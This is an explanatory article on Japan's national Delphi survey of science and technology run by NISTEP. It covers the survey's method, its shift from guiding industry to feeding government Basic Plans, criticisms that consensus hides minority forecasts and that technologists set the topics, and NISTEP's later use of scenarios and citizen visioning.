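# Criticisms of Japan's national Delphi survey of science and technology, and how NISTEP changed the method

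## How the Japanese survey works and what it is for

The Japanese government has run a national science and technology forecasting exercise about every five years since 1971. Its core is a Delphi survey, a questionnaire that the same experts answer at least twice, seeing the group's earlier answers before each new round. The experts judge several hundred topics, each a future technology or social change, and estimate when it will arrive and how much it matters to Japan. The Science and Technology Agency ran the first four surveys. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), now an institute of the education and science ministry, has run them since the fifth, in 1992.

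Critics have made four main complaints about the survey: consensus hides minority opinions, technical insiders write the questions and start from technology, social and ethical issues get too little attention, and the method handles abrupt changes poorly, such as the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence. How serious each complaint is depends partly on the survey's purpose, which has changed since 1971.

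### The procedure, as of 2019

For the eleventh survey (2019), for example, seven field committees with 74 members in total began by writing 702 topics describing developments that might come about by 2050, according to NISTEP's preliminary report of the results, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019). Some are machines, such as a quantum computer that keeps several hundred quantum bits stable. Others are states of society, such as one in which ordinary people make at least 30% of their everyday payments in a blockchain currency that central banks do not control.

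To have them judged, NISTEP planned to ask a standing network of about 2,000 experts, some 80 learned societies and similar bodies, and people on wider lists, which included about 130,000 researchers in a national database. The web questionnaire was open from 20 February to 25 March 2019 and received 6,697 replies.

Respondents graded each topic's present importance to Japan, bearing in mind the society they would like to see in 30 years, and Japan's present competitiveness in it. NISTEP converts these grades into scores from +2 (very high) to −2 (very low) and averages them. Respondents also gave two dates. Technical realisation is when the technology first works somewhere in the world, even if only in a laboratory. Social realisation is when it is in use in Japanese society or, for a topic that is not a technology, when the law, norm or social agreement in question exists. For each date,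 respondents ticked either a five-year band or one of "already realised", "2051 or later", "will not be realised" and "don't know". Finally, they chose the policy measures needed for technical and for social realisation, from training people to changing the law.

The second round (a round is one pass of the questionnaire) ran from 16 May to 14 June. NISTEP showed the first-round respondents the collected results and asked them to reconsider the same questions. This time 5,352 replied, a fifth fewer than in the first round. NISTEP says it repeats the questions to produce convergence, a narrowing of the answers between rounds. Two of its researchers, Yokoo and Koshiba, tested that effect on the tenth survey in *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析* (2016). The twelfth survey kept the same design. NISTEP's call for respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), announced about 836 topics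 in eight fields, a horizon of 2055, and a second round open only to people who had answered the first.

Two statistics summarise the dates. If 100 people estimate when a topic will be realised and we order their answers from earliest to latest, the median is the date in the middle. The interquartile range runs from roughly the 25th answer to the 75th, so it covers the middle half of the group. Two topics can share a median of 2035 while one has a range of 2033 to 2037 and the other a range of 2028 to 2045. Respondents agree more closely about the first topic, but the median alone doesn't show this. "Will not be realised" and "don't know" are not dates, so a reader has to look for those answers separately.

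NISTEP printed the medians in its lists of topics for information technology and services. The medians for the blockchain payments topic are 2027 for technical realisation and 2033 for social realisation, the longest gap among the field's 107 topics. These single years were calculated from five-year bands, so they look more precise than the answers they are based on. Each topic also had far fewer respondents than the national total suggests, because nobody answered every topic. The payments topic was dated by 93 people, and other topics in the field received between about 60 and about 250 replies.

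### Why the government chose Delphi

The Delphi method came to Japan from the United States. In a 1972 book, Makino Noboru of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, who chaired the main committee from the first survey to the seventh, gave three reasons for adopting it. Iwai (2016), *未来予測と社会の関係性の変化に関する研究*, a student thesis at the University of Tokyo, quotes them. First, the agency wanted to forecast new technologies rather than extrapolate the trends of technologies already making steady progress. Second, it wanted to mobilise many experts and work towards a national consensus, which Makino thought impossible without a questionnaire. Third, it wanted numerical forecasts, because numbers make the direction of technology easier to grasp. The later criticism of consensus is therefore partly a criticism of one of the government's original aims.

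Kerstin Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, adds that a Delphi survey lets a group develop a consensus without direct confrontation, since its members settle conflicts of judgment on paper. She thinks this advantage mattered in Japan. Cuhls works at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany, which cooperated with NISTEP on the fifth and sixth surveys. Iwai reports a related point from Makino's book, that rank, a loud voice and the mood of the room count for less when each person fills in a form alone.

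Yoda (2010) points out in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* that writers on the Japanese surveys used "consensus" to mean both agreement about where technology was heading and a shared commitment to getting there. That commitment helps to explain why the surveys continued after the oil shock of the 1970s. Cuhls writes that forecasting fell out of favour in most other countries because forecasters had not foreseen the shock. The Japanese organisers concluded instead that an unpredictable future made it more important to update what people knew and to shape events actively. On this view, a wrong forecast date matters little if the topic prompted people to work on it.

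### From a guide for industry to an input for government plans

In 1971 the survey was meant to prompt action mostly by companies, which did most of Japan's research. The country was catching up with the West, and the government wanted long-term visions to guide it. Cuhls gives the example of the fax machine, which ministries, drawing on the Delphi results, clearly signaled companies to back in 1972. She sees a moderate link between the early surveys and public policy, but no explicit role for them in it. Iwai, who read the reports of the first nine surveys, gives a slightly different account. The first report already named two purposes, to provide material for the government's long-term science plan and to guide private research, and both remained until the seventh survey (2001). From the eighth (2005), the private purpose disappears, and supplying the government's plan becomes the main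 one.

Two reforms took place between those dates. The Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995 obliged the government to issue a Basic Plan for science and technology every five years, starting in 1996. In January 2001 a reorganisation of the ministries created the Council for Science and Technology Policy, which the prime minister chairs and which compiles the Basic Plans. The survey now had one main customer, which worked to a five-year schedule. Cuhls reports that NISTEP ran the eighth survey earlier than usual to have data ready for the third plan.

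Yoda compared the dates of the sixth, seventh and eighth surveys with those of the government's Basic Plans and found that only the eighth left enough time to influence a plan. The second round of the sixth survey took place in December 1996, five months after the government had decided the first plan, so it cannot have influenced that plan. The second round of the seventh took place in December 2000, only three months before the second plan.

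It is harder to say whether the survey changed anything. NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査の実施について」 参考資料* (2018), a set of slides for a ministry meeting, credits the eighth survey with showing high potential in four fields: information and communications, life sciences, nanotechnology and materials, and the environment. NISTEP says officials then used the results in choosing priorities for the third plan. But Cuhls records that the second plan had already named the same four fields in 2001. These dates suggest that the survey supported a choice the government had largely made.

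Timing is again a question for the twelfth survey. Kurogi (2025) writes in *第12回科学技術予測調査* that the survey is meant to supply basic material for the Basic Plan and for other science and innovation policy. NISTEP (2024) paired it with the seventh plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, and expected to publish in 2024 or 2025. The general report appeared on 6 March 2026, according to the science journalist Koiwai (2026). Officials may well have seen results earlier, but the finished report came very late for a plan starting that year.

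As the purpose moved, NISTEP put other methods around the Delphi survey. The table follows the charts in its slides of 2018 and 2024.

| Survey | Methods added |
|---|---|
| First to sixth (1971–1997) | Delphi survey |
| Seventh (2001) | Needs study |
| Eighth (2005) | Scenarios, bibliometrics |
| Ninth (2010) | Regional workshops |
| Tenth (2015) | Visioning |
| Eleventh (2019) | Horizon scanning |
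| Twelfth (2022–2024) | None |

A scenario is a written account of a possible or desired future and the path to it. Bibliometrics here means using citations between scientific papers to find fast-growing research areas. Visioning starts from the society people want. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change.

### Doubts about whether anyone uses the results

An evaluation submitted to the Council in 2014–15 acknowledged the survey programme as an important concept but found that policymakers hardly knew it any more. Cuhls reports this second-hand, from remarks by the team that carried out the survey, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem. One official explanation was that the internet had removed the survey's old advantage. In 1971 government and universities held most of the information about where research was going, and that alone made a thick report of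 forecasts valuable. Policymakers hardly knew the survey even though, according to Cuhls, NISTEP had directed its work more and more at government and less at the public after the eighth survey. In 2016 she was unsure whether the surveys would continue.

Some years earlier, Yoda had asked participants about the surveys' influence. His study covered the sixth, seventh and eighth surveys and two exercises from 2006–07 that relied on expert panels and did not run their own Delphi surveys. He interviewed a few leading panel members from each in July and August 2008, then sent a web questionnaire to every participant whose address he could find. He received 577 replies, with response rates ranging from 13% for the seventh survey to 28% for the eighth.

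Of the respondents, 43% rated the overall impact on policy as weak or moderately weak, 41% as neither weak nor strong, and 16% as moderately strong or strong. Four in five thought the impact was inadequate. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), the average rose from 2.47 for the sixth survey to 2.57 for the seventh and 2.70 for the eighth, but the differences were not statistically significant. The eighth survey scored only modestly even though NISTEP had timed and designed it for the third Basic Plan. One of its panel members called the Delphi report "a dictionary-like document" that does not lead directly to policy, and said that the ministries had more detailed studies of their own.

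Among participants who found the impact of the three Delphi surveys inadequate, only between 4% and 7% gave the methodology as a reason. Between 23% and 30% thought the results were unclear, about half blamed a lack of effort inside government, and around 60% blamed a lack of public interest. Yoda's figures are therefore good evidence of disappointment, but they give little support to the idea that a better questionnaire would have prevented it.

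These results call for caution because the response rates are low, some people were recalling events more than ten years old, and scientists' impressions of policy may be inaccurate. Yoda checked whether ignorance of the survey's effects might explain the low scores. People who followed news of those effects did rate the survey's impact higher, but even the seven panel members who followed it most closely averaged only 3.14, barely above the middle of the scale. Yoda also worked at the Institute for Future Technology, which had administered the surveys since the fourth, and he chose his interviewees on a colleague's advice. If that connection biased him, it would probably have made his findings more favorable to the survey.

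Companies that had bought the report were more satisfied. Yoda notes that in 2000 NISTEP surveyed buyers of the sixth survey's results and received 175 answers. About 60% found the results valuable for planning their research, though buyers are more likely than other firms to view the survey favourably.

Iwai goes further than Yoda and calls the effectiveness of the Delphi survey doubtful today. The evidence in Iwai's thesis is a claim that no other advanced country still runs such a survey regularly, which reflects fashion as much as quality, and an interview with Wada, a director of the institute (since renamed) that employed Yoda. Wada thought the method worked fairly well for basic science, but doubted that collecting majority opinion suits technologies whose fate depends on society. For those, he preferred workshops where people examine why they differ. I would give the interview limited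 weight because it is one insider's view in a student thesis. Iwai also describes a loss of enthusiasm in the press, contrasting a 1982 front-page story in the *Yomiuri* with a 2010 headline in a trade paper about whether the survey had served its purpose.

In 2026, the communications ministry (総務省) reproduced results of the twelfth survey in a background paper, *（参考）今後のテクノロジーの進展の見通し*. This shows that some officials still read the survey, but not whether it changed any decision.

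### Did criticism change the method, or did policy?

NISTEP mostly attributes the added methods in the table to changes in policy rather than to criticism. Its 2018 slides describe a survey that moved from the supply of technology to social needs, then to solving social problems, and then to building visions of society, as policy changed. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) states more directly that the framework changed "to meet the requirements from policymakers". Iwai also explains the changes mainly by policy. NISTEP's own account is not decisive, because an institute inside a ministry has an interest in looking responsive, but the dates fit it well. The largest change of method came with the eighth survey, the first that NISTEP designed for the new Council.

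There is also evidence that criticism influenced the method. Cuhls writes that the organisers added scenarios to the eighth survey in response to concerns about the consensual nature of Delphi surveys, and invited outstanding individuals to write them. Policy demand is supposed to explain the changes to that survey, but both causes were probably at work, and they may have affected different parts of it. A workshop held alongside the questionnaire can give policymakers a vision of society, but objections to convergence concern the questionnaire itself, which NISTEP has changed much less. It moved the questionnaire online for the tenth survey, mainly to save money, and has revised the questions over the years, but in the twelfth the same people still answer the same questions twice.

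## Consensus and the loss of minority opinions

In 1986 physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors could. Some experts who answered one of the Japanese surveys a few months earlier had hinted that success might come early. Yokoo and Koshiba, who open their paper on convergence with this example, write that the published result could not reflect these hints because it summarized what most respondents thought. In their view, convergence on the majority opinion is useful in long-range forecasting, where expert judgment is the only evidence, but it also loses minority opinions based on sharp insight.

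The criticism comes from NISTEP's own researchers, although their paper gives their personal views and not the institute's. Their example is weak evidence. Yokoo and Koshiba don't say how many people hinted at early success or what they wrote. They also chose the example with hindsight. A survey of hundreds of topics will contain many early guesses, and people remember the one that came true. Measuring what the survey loses by hiding such guesses would also require counting the ones that proved wrong. Their word for the hints, 記述, suggests written remarks and not dates. If so, no average of dates could have shown them, however many rounds NISTEP ran.

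### How an early answer disappears

Suppose the early opinion does take the form of a date, and 20 experts each give a date for the same topic in both rounds.

| Year given | Experts in first round | Experts in second round |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 2 |
| 2040 | 4 | 2 |
| 2045 | 8 | 12 |
| 2050 | 4 | 2 |
| 2055 | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, the median is 2045 and the interquartile range runs from 2040 to 2050. Neither figure shows that two experts expect the technology in 2028, 17 years before the median. Both figures would be the same if those experts had answered 2040.

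In the second round, the two early experts keep their answers, while two people move from 2040 to 2045 and two from 2050 to 2045. The median stays at 2045, but the range shrinks from ten years to zero because the middle half of the group now gives the same year. Only four of the 20 experts changed their answers, yet a reader of the second result would think the group agreed almost completely.

A minority opinion can be lost in two ways. The summary can leave it out, which happens even after one round, or the person who holds it can give it up after seeing what the others think. Criticism of Delphi surveys usually concerns the pressure to agree, but dropping the second round would not stop the summary from leaving out the two experts who answered 2028.

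### The test on the tenth survey

Yokoo and Koshiba used the tenth survey (2015) to measure the effect of the second round. In September 2014 NISTEP invited 5,237 people to judge 932 topics, and 4,309 replied. In October 1,933 of them, or 45%, answered the second round. In every survey up to the ninth, more than 80% had answered again, so both rounds had covered nearly the same group. In the tenth, the results could differ between rounds either because people had changed their minds or because the group answering had changed.

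To separate the two, the researchers first compared everyone in the first round with everyone in the second. Then they compared the first-round and second-round answers of only the people who had answered both times. They counted a date or range as changed if it moved by more than one year.

| Share of topics | All respondents | Same people in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical realisation: median later | 22% | 16% |
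| Technical realisation: median earlier | 6% | 8% |
| Technical realisation: range narrower | 41% | 38% |
| Social realisation: median later | 25% | 17% |
| Social realisation: median earlier | 6% | 10% |
| Social realisation: range narrower | 57% | 48% |

Among the same people, the median did not change for roughly three topics in four. When it moved later, it was usually by two or three years. For technical realisation, 127 of the 153 topics that moved later did so by no more than three years. The ranges changed far more often than the medians. For social realisation, many topics started with ranges of ten years or more, but after the second round ranges of about five years were the most common. Ratings of importance, competitiveness and the other research characteristics hardly changed.

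The comparison also shows that the low response exaggerated the shift towards later dates. Across all respondents, the share of topics that moved later exceeded the share that moved earlier by 16 percentage points for technical realisation and 19 for social realisation. Among people who answered both rounds, the gaps were 8 and 7 points. At least half of the apparent shift therefore came from the change in who responded. Yokoo and Koshiba also found that, on many topics, the people who returned had already given later dates in the first round than the people who dropped out. So some early forecasts disappeared because the people who gave them left the survey, not because they changed their minds.

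The effect of the dropouts is harder to judge. The researchers compared the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. The two groups' median dates for technical realisation were within a year of each other on only 49% of topics, and those for social realisation on 41%. These differences were larger than those the second round produced, but each group averaged just over 30 people per topic, and groups that small will differ by chance. The differences in dates were statistically significant for only about a tenth of topics.

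Comparing only the people who answered both rounds leaves out the 55% who did not return, who might have held to their opinions more or less firmly than the 45% who did. Even among those who returned, the group answering a given topic was not identical in both rounds, since respondents could skip a topic in the second round or estimate a date for it for the first time. Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that anyone who wants the effect of repeating the survey must first secure a high second-round response.

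They also followed individual answers, counting answers rather than people, so someone who judged 14 topics, about the average, counts 14 times for each question. For technical realisation, 85% of dates did not change, 11% moved towards the most common answer and 4.7% moved away from it. For social realisation, the figures were 82%, 13% and 4.7%. So few changes could narrow the range on so many topics because, as the invented example shows, a few moves near the edges of the middle half are enough.

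### Correction or conformity?

These movements have two possible explanations. The first is that the second round corrects mistakes. Yokoo and Koshiba describe the first-round results as slightly optimistic and note that dates also moved later between rounds in past surveys. The changes were most common for distant dates and for social realisation, which depends on much besides the technology. Even specialists have little evidence for judging these, so they have good reason to consider what 60 colleagues think.

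Respondents may instead simply be conforming. In an earlier report on the same test, *中長期的な科学技術予測における専門家見解の収れん傾向*, Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara (2015) saw the changed answers as showing a tendency to follow majority and average opinions. They measured movement towards both the most common answer and the mean, and found a stronger pattern for the mean. For technical realisation, 13.5% of dates moved towards the mean and 1.8% moved away from it. They left open what it means when answers converge or fail to converge.

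The detailed counts in the 2016 paper rule out the simplest version of each explanation. Early and late forecasts both moved towards the middle, whereas late dates should have stayed where they were if the second round mainly corrected optimism. Of 2,601 answers that put technical realisation in 2019 or earlier, 678 (26%) moved later, and of 1,994 that put it in 2031 or later, 453 (23%) moved earlier. People also became more confident that the technologies would arrive at all, which reduced the sceptical minority. Among answers of "will not be realised", 8% changed to "will be realised", while only 0.1% changed in the opposite direction. Among "don't know" answers, 12% became "will be realised".

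However, nearly three quarters of the earliest dates remained after the experts saw the majority's answer. Not all of these were minority opinions, since 2019 was an ordinary answer for an easy topic. Still, the figures suggest that experts don't give way as soon as they find themselves outnumbered, and that the summary hides more early opinions than the pressure to agree removes. If so, NISTEP could recover many of the lost opinions by printing the earliest and latest answers beside the median, whichever round it uses.

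Beyond this, the data cannot show whether respondents were correcting their forecasts or conforming to the majority, because both would move answers towards the centre. For topics that have since come about, it would help to compare each round's median with the true date. NISTEP's follow-up work doesn't make this comparison. According to its 2018 slides, committee members judged in 2009 whether topics from the first five surveys had come about, regardless of the year. About 70% had, fully or partly, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the forecast dates were.

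Knowing why respondents changed their answers would also help. Someone who moves a date because a colleague knows of an obstacle has learned something, unlike someone who moves it to avoid looking foolish. Yokoo and Koshiba had no record of people's reasons, and they did not check whether specialists moved less than others. They also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the results, so some changes may have come from thinking about the question again rather than from the feedback.

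### Scenarios by selected individuals

NISTEP had tried to make room for individual judgment ten years earlier, with the scenarios in its eighth survey. Cuhls traces these scenarios to worries about consensus and describes how the organisers produced them. A committee drew up 48 themes, including regenerative medicine for a long-lived society, energy conservation and new ways of evaluating science. It used early results from the study of fast-growing research areas, the work of the Delphi subcommittees and outside suggestions. The organisers then invited distinguished researchers to write scenarios on these themes. Each scenario analysed the present situation, set out key developments with dates, and listed actions for Japan.

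Unlike a median, a scenario includes the argument for its date, so a reader can judge the writer's reasons for expecting an early breakthrough. But scenarios preserve only the opinions of people whom the organisers choose. NISTEP says it chose the writers by co-nomination, in which experts name other experts. This favours people whom many colleagues respect. They may well hold unusual opinions, but an obscure respondent with a good hunch about superconductors would probably not have been chosen. The scenarios looked 10 to 30 years ahead from 2005, so some of their dates have now passed. Comparing those forecasts with the Delphi medians on the same subjects would show whether the individual writers were more accurate.

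### From first-round results back to convergence

In the tenth survey, in 2015, NISTEP made the first-round answers the main result. Until then, Yokoo and Koshiba explain, those answers had served only as reference material for the second round. NISTEP wanted to treat the spread of expert opinion as a sign of where innovation might be possible, and to pick up minority opinions that showed foresight. To make up for the lack of convergence, it appealed to members of more than 100 learned societies and let people choose narrow subfields they knew well.

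This is NISTEP's most direct answer to the criticism, and it solves part of the problem. First-round ranges are wider, so they show disagreement more accurately. They still leave out the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, where a forecast like the one about superconductors would usually fall. The choice was also convenient, because the second round, with a 45% response, would have made a weak main result. Yokoo and Koshiba, however, present the decision as one of principle.

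NISTEP abandoned the approach of 2015 in its next survey. Its *第 11 回科学技術予測調査 S&T Foresight 2019 総合報告書* (2019) again gives an average view as the aim, and NISTEP also sought convergence in the twelfth survey. No published reason for the change is known. In *第11回科学技術予測調査* (2019), Akaike and Yokoo attribute the eleventh survey's design to rapid technical change, its growing impact on society and an uncertain political and economic outlook, none of which is obviously a reason to prefer an average view.

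Yokoo and Koshiba's conclusion comes closest to explaining why NISTEP went back to convergence. They argue that few people have enough expertise in emerging subjects, and even those few cannot answer with confidence, so convergence may be a useful tool, provided that there are enough qualified respondents and the second-round response is high. Yokoo worked on the eleventh survey, which received about 80% as many replies in its second round as in its first, close to the level of the older surveys. NISTEP may therefore have gone back to convergence because it could once again do it properly, but this is an inference from the dates and figures.

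The argument is also in tension with the paper's opening. In early 1986, few people could answer questions about high-temperature superconductivity with confidence, and the majority's view was the wrong one to converge on. Yokoo and Koshiba partly address this problem by proposing workshops and interviews alongside the questionnaire, where experts could discuss a technology's background and possible effects in depth. They also suggest repeating fewer questions and letting people revise their answers during an open period while the results update in real time.

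The eleventh questionnaire affected minority opinions in two opposite ways. NISTEP planned a free-text section for each topic, with space for remarks on technical and social realisation, where dissenters could give their reasons. But it also replaced single years with five-year bands, and the earliest band covered every date up to 2025. A shift of two or three years, the typical change in the tenth survey, can now fall within one band and go unrecorded.

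## Who writes the questions, who answers, and where society comes in

A survey collects opinions only on the topics it lists, and for decades technical experts wrote the Japanese list. Cuhls criticizes the fifth and sixth surveys (1992 and 1997) for relying on assumptions about society's needs that came from the technologists who chose the topics. She also notes that experts want their own subjects on the agenda, which can bring budgets and public support, though she says they also sincerely want to help the country. Cuhls doesn't discuss the importance ratings, but her remarks suggest a further problem, that people with a stake in a field also rate its importance.

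In the sixth survey, the organisers asked the technical subcommittees to consider ageing, safety and the environment when they set topics. Researchers compared the finished list with everyday life only later, when it was too late to add topics. Their study, published in 1999, used government white papers and opinion polls, and matched 326 topics to seven aspects of daily life, such as health, housing and water. The technologists had covered most of these aspects well. Where they had not, either the list lacked a technology or the solution was not technical, such as a change of lifestyle.

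### Who answered the tenth survey

Yokoo and Koshiba report that 78% of first-round respondents to the tenth survey (2015) worked in research and development and 14% in management. About half (49%) belonged to academic institutions, 36% to companies and similar organisations, and 14% to public bodies. Only 3% gave their age as under 30. NISTEP asked all respondents to rate each topic's importance from both a scientific and a social point of view, so the people judging what would be valuable to society were mostly researchers.

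But few respondents were specialists in the topics they judged. They rated their own expertise on each topic as high, medium, low or none, and skipped the topic if they chose "none". On average, about 60% of the remaining ratings were low, 30% medium and 10% to 20% high. This weakens the charge of self-interest, because someone who knows little about a technology probably doesn't depend on its funding, though they may still work in a related field that would gain from the same budget. Comparing the importance scores given by people with high and low expertise would test the charge directly.

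Yokoo and Koshiba think the tenth survey's respondents were more specialised than these ratings suggest. Half of them answered topics in only one of the survey's 84 subfields, whereas each respondent to the ninth survey answered between 40% and 70% of the topics in a whole field. However, if respondents had become much more specialised, their self-ratings should have risen sharply, but the shares of "high" and "low" ratings changed by only about five percentage points.

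### The case for specialists only

In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) analysed the fifth survey, whose respondents included both specialists and people with less expertise. They concluded that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results.

The questionnaire mixes two kinds of question, and no single group of respondents is suited to answer both. Battery specialists are best placed to judge when a battery will reach a certain energy density, which is a question of fact. But they have no special authority on whether that battery matters more to Japan than better dementia care, which is partly a question of values, and they may have a stake in the answer.

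Some evidence suggests that the choice of respondents affects judgments of importance more than expected dates. Germany repeated the fifth survey with its own experts, and NISTEP found that the two countries' expected dates differed only slightly, but their views on which technologies were important sometimes differed greatly. Those differences don't prove bias, since the two countries may have different needs.

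Limiting the survey to specialists would also leave very few answers per topic. An average of 64 people judged each topic in the first round of the tenth survey. If 10% to 20% of them had high expertise, each median would be based on answers from about 6 to 13 people, who would also be the most likely to have a stake in the topic. NISTEP could avoid part of the conflict by taking dates from specialists and ratings of importance from a wider group, but in the tenth survey it asked the same people for both.

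### Needs committees and panels

The organisers first let more people add to the list of technologies in the mid-1990s, when they asked respondents in a small joint survey with Germany to propose any that the questionnaire had missed. Only people the organisers had already chosen to answer the survey could make these proposals.

The seventh survey (2001) brought in people from outside technology. Cuhls describes three committees of experts from the cultural and social sciences, which covered new social and economic systems, the ageing society, and safety and security. The committees identified needs for the next 30 years and then assessed the technical results against them. The Institute for Future Technology, which administered the survey, planned to use non-technical views to set the topics and analyse the answers. It also created a field for distribution, management and services, and added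 topics about institutions and lifestyles. These changes responded quite directly to the criticism that the questions started from technology. But the people brought in were still experts, and 14 technological fields remained at the centre of the survey.

For the eighth survey (2005), the institute wanted to borrow participatory methods from abroad, where foresight exercises had begun to involve people from all parts of society. The organisers compiled a list of needs from the seventh survey, white papers and writing on industry, and consulted academics. They then gave the list to three panels, one each of academics, members of the public and business executives. In a separate trial, 109 experts judged how far science and technology could help meet each need.

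Citizens therefore had a say in what society needed, but they worked from a list that others had drafted, and experts decided what technology could do about those needs. The headings were also broad: one was a peaceful, safe society that gives people peace of mind, which almost any technology could be said to serve.

### The ethics score and its replacement

NISTEP's Yokoo and Kurogi (2020) trace how the questionnaire's treatment of society changed over 50 years. The first five surveys listed ethics, politics and culture among the obstacles that might hold a technology back. The sixth and seventh let respondents report concerns about a technology's effects on nature, on safety, or on ethics, culture and society. In the tenth, respondents rated from 1 to 4 how much each topic required attention to ethics and public acceptance. Cuhls lists the topics with the highest ethics scores, including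 these six.

| Topic | Ethics | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility treatment with reproductive cells made from human iPS cells | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One database of older people's health, hobbies and daily activity | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| System that works out employees' relationships from their behaviour | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Businesses that manage customers' behavioural data as banks do | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Artificial uterus | 3.6 | 2.8 |
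| Human organs for transplant grown from animal embryos | 3.6 | 3.0 |

(iPS cells are ordinary body cells that scientists have reprogrammed so that they can develop into other types.)

Cuhls calls the results "still unspecified" and regards them only as material for further debate. She says the score covers morals, values, safety and security all at once. The infertility treatment's score of 3.9 therefore shows officials that a debate is needed, but not whether respondents were worried about the child's health, the cell donor's consent, or making reproductive cells in a laboratory at all.

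The ethics scores were also slightly less stable than the others. Yokoo and Koshiba found that they changed noticeably between rounds for 7% of topics, compared with 2% for importance, and suggest that experts disagree more about ethics. The changes were most common on topics with few respondents, so chance probably explains some of them.

NISTEP dropped the score from the eleventh survey (2019). Instead, respondents could choose "responding to ethical, legal and social issues" from the list of policy measures needed to realise a topic. According to Yokoo and Kurogi, this can be read as a sign that science and society, once opposed, now advance together. The new item is easier for a ministry to act on, but respondents can no longer grade how serious the issues are. It also makes ethics one of the steps towards realising a technology, so someone who thinks that Japan should never build an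 artificial uterus can say so only in the free-text remarks.

### Starting from the society people want

NISTEP tried to reverse the order of the questions through visioning. In January 2018, about 100 people from industry, universities and government met to describe the Japan they wanted in 2040, and produced 50 visions. One was a society in which robots have rights and nobody can tell them from people. Another, the "Edo public bath society", had neighbours who know and help each other like an extended family.

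Seven expert committees wrote the survey's 702 topics in parallel with these visions, not from them, and NISTEP brought the two together afterwards in a workshop. Some participants worked backward from a desired society to the topics that might help bring it about, while others started with the topics and asked what kind of society they might lead to. Yokoo and Kurogi, giving their personal views and not the institute's, compared the results. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

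| Field | Topics | Linked to a vision when starting from society | Linked from either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, food and biotechnology | 97 | 96% | 96% |
| Health and life sciences | 96 | 85% | 89% |
| Environment, resources and energy | 106 | 63% | 91% |
| Information technology and services | 107 | 41% | 67% |
| Cities, construction and transport | 95 | 38% | 53% |
| Materials, devices and processes | 101 | 29% | 43% |
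| Space, ocean, earth and basic science | 100 | 19% | 31% |
| All fields | 702 | 53% | 67% |

Participants working backward from visions of society identified nearly all the topics in agriculture but less than a fifth of those in space and basic science. The same pattern appears when related topics are grouped across fields. Participants linked the visions to all 12 topics in a group on robots that support people, but to only 3 of 19 in a group on electronic and quantum devices. It is easier to imagine living with a robot than to say which part of a pleasant life in 2040 will depend on a quantum device. A government that funded only the technologies named in its visions could neglect the research that those technologies depend on.

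The comparison is limited because the participants were matching topics to visions, not deciding what to fund, and because the scenarios, according to Yokoo and Kurogi, mostly took the viewpoint of people's daily lives. Starting from technology doesn't fully protect basic research either, because Delphi respondents rated basic technologies as less important than those that meet an obvious social need. In information technology, for instance, the unlinked topics averaged 0.78 for importance on a scale from −2 to +2, and the linked ones averaged 0.91.

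Working backward also produced ideas that were missing from the experts' topics, such as inner fulfilment, the value of older ways of life, and public control over technology. Yokoo and Kurogi conclude that the survey needs to work both forward and backward.

### Citizens in the twelfth survey

According to Okamura (2024), a NISTEP researcher, the institute had drawn its earlier visions mainly from researchers and based them on changes that might happen anyway. For the twelfth survey (2022–2024), it asked the public for their views, especially young people who will be running society in 20 or 30 years. About 260 people contributed through an online questionnaire, two workshops, and a study of 28 "visionaries", whom NISTEP expected to shape the future.

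The questionnaire received 160 valid replies between November 2022 and January 2023. Okamura and Yamada of NISTEP report that the institute advertised it through a press release, social media, education ministry programmes and emails to contacts, and also asked workshop participants to help. About 60% of respondents were women, 65 were in their twenties, and more than half were students or part-time workers. Most were already interested in science and technology. The questionnaire brought in the young people missing from the tenth survey, but Okamura and Yamada warn that its results cannot be generalised to the public.

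When these citizens were asked to describe a scene from daily life around 2045 to 2055, 117 of them wrote about a society that relies more on technology, and only four about a return to nature. Some of the scenes were dark. One man in his early forties imagined that exercise had become a social problem, with the gap between rich and poor visible in people's bodies.

NISTEP combined the questionnaire, the workshops and the study of visionaries into six visions:

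- a society where people accept differences and support one another
- one where people and regions connect freely, with room for discovery, play and challenge
- one free of worry about survival, where considerate technology gives people time to spare
- one where people can shape their own lives in ways that are kind to others and the planet
- one that revises its institutions and customs as times change
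- one built on the wisdom of local communities and their culture, history and view of nature

Okamura finds these visions more down-to-earth and less eccentric than ones based on what technology can do. She also notes that they closely fit the ideas of well-being and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so the public exercise partly arrived at ideas that governments already used. The remaining problems she lists include the small number of participants, how representative they were, and whether people agree on the visions.

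### How NISTEP built the scenarios

NISTEP regrouped the six visions into four themes and recruited 46 practitioners from research, industry and policy to write scenarios about them. It found most of the practitioners through an open call, but recruited policy staff mainly through their organisations. NISTEP's Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi (2025) describe the process.

Each group first agreed on how its subject had changed up to the present. It then worked out a path to growth, in which expansion continues as most governments assume, and a path to collapse, in which existing systems fail. Next it described a transformation, a deep change in technology and values, and identified the turning points that would determine whether society reached it. The groups drew on NISTEP's Delphi results and on signs of change from horizon scanning.

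Eight outside experts commented on the drafts. Then 40 citizens, aged from their teens to over 70 and also recruited by open call, discussed the transformation drafts online and again described the futures they wanted. The practitioners met once more, revised the problems to be solved to reach each future, and listed actions for government, companies, universities and citizens. They finished with 12 scenarios, covering three futures for each of the four themes.

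One theme, "voyage", is about taking part in society. It begins with people moving around more and social systems becoming less stable. The outcome then depends on whether individual happiness can be combined with a sustainable society. In the collapse scenario, people depend on AI and lose their creativity. In the transformation scenario, they use AI as a partner in discussion, and society includes everyone. They can also choose how much to take part in public life, and can express degrees of support for a proposal instead of only voting for or against it.

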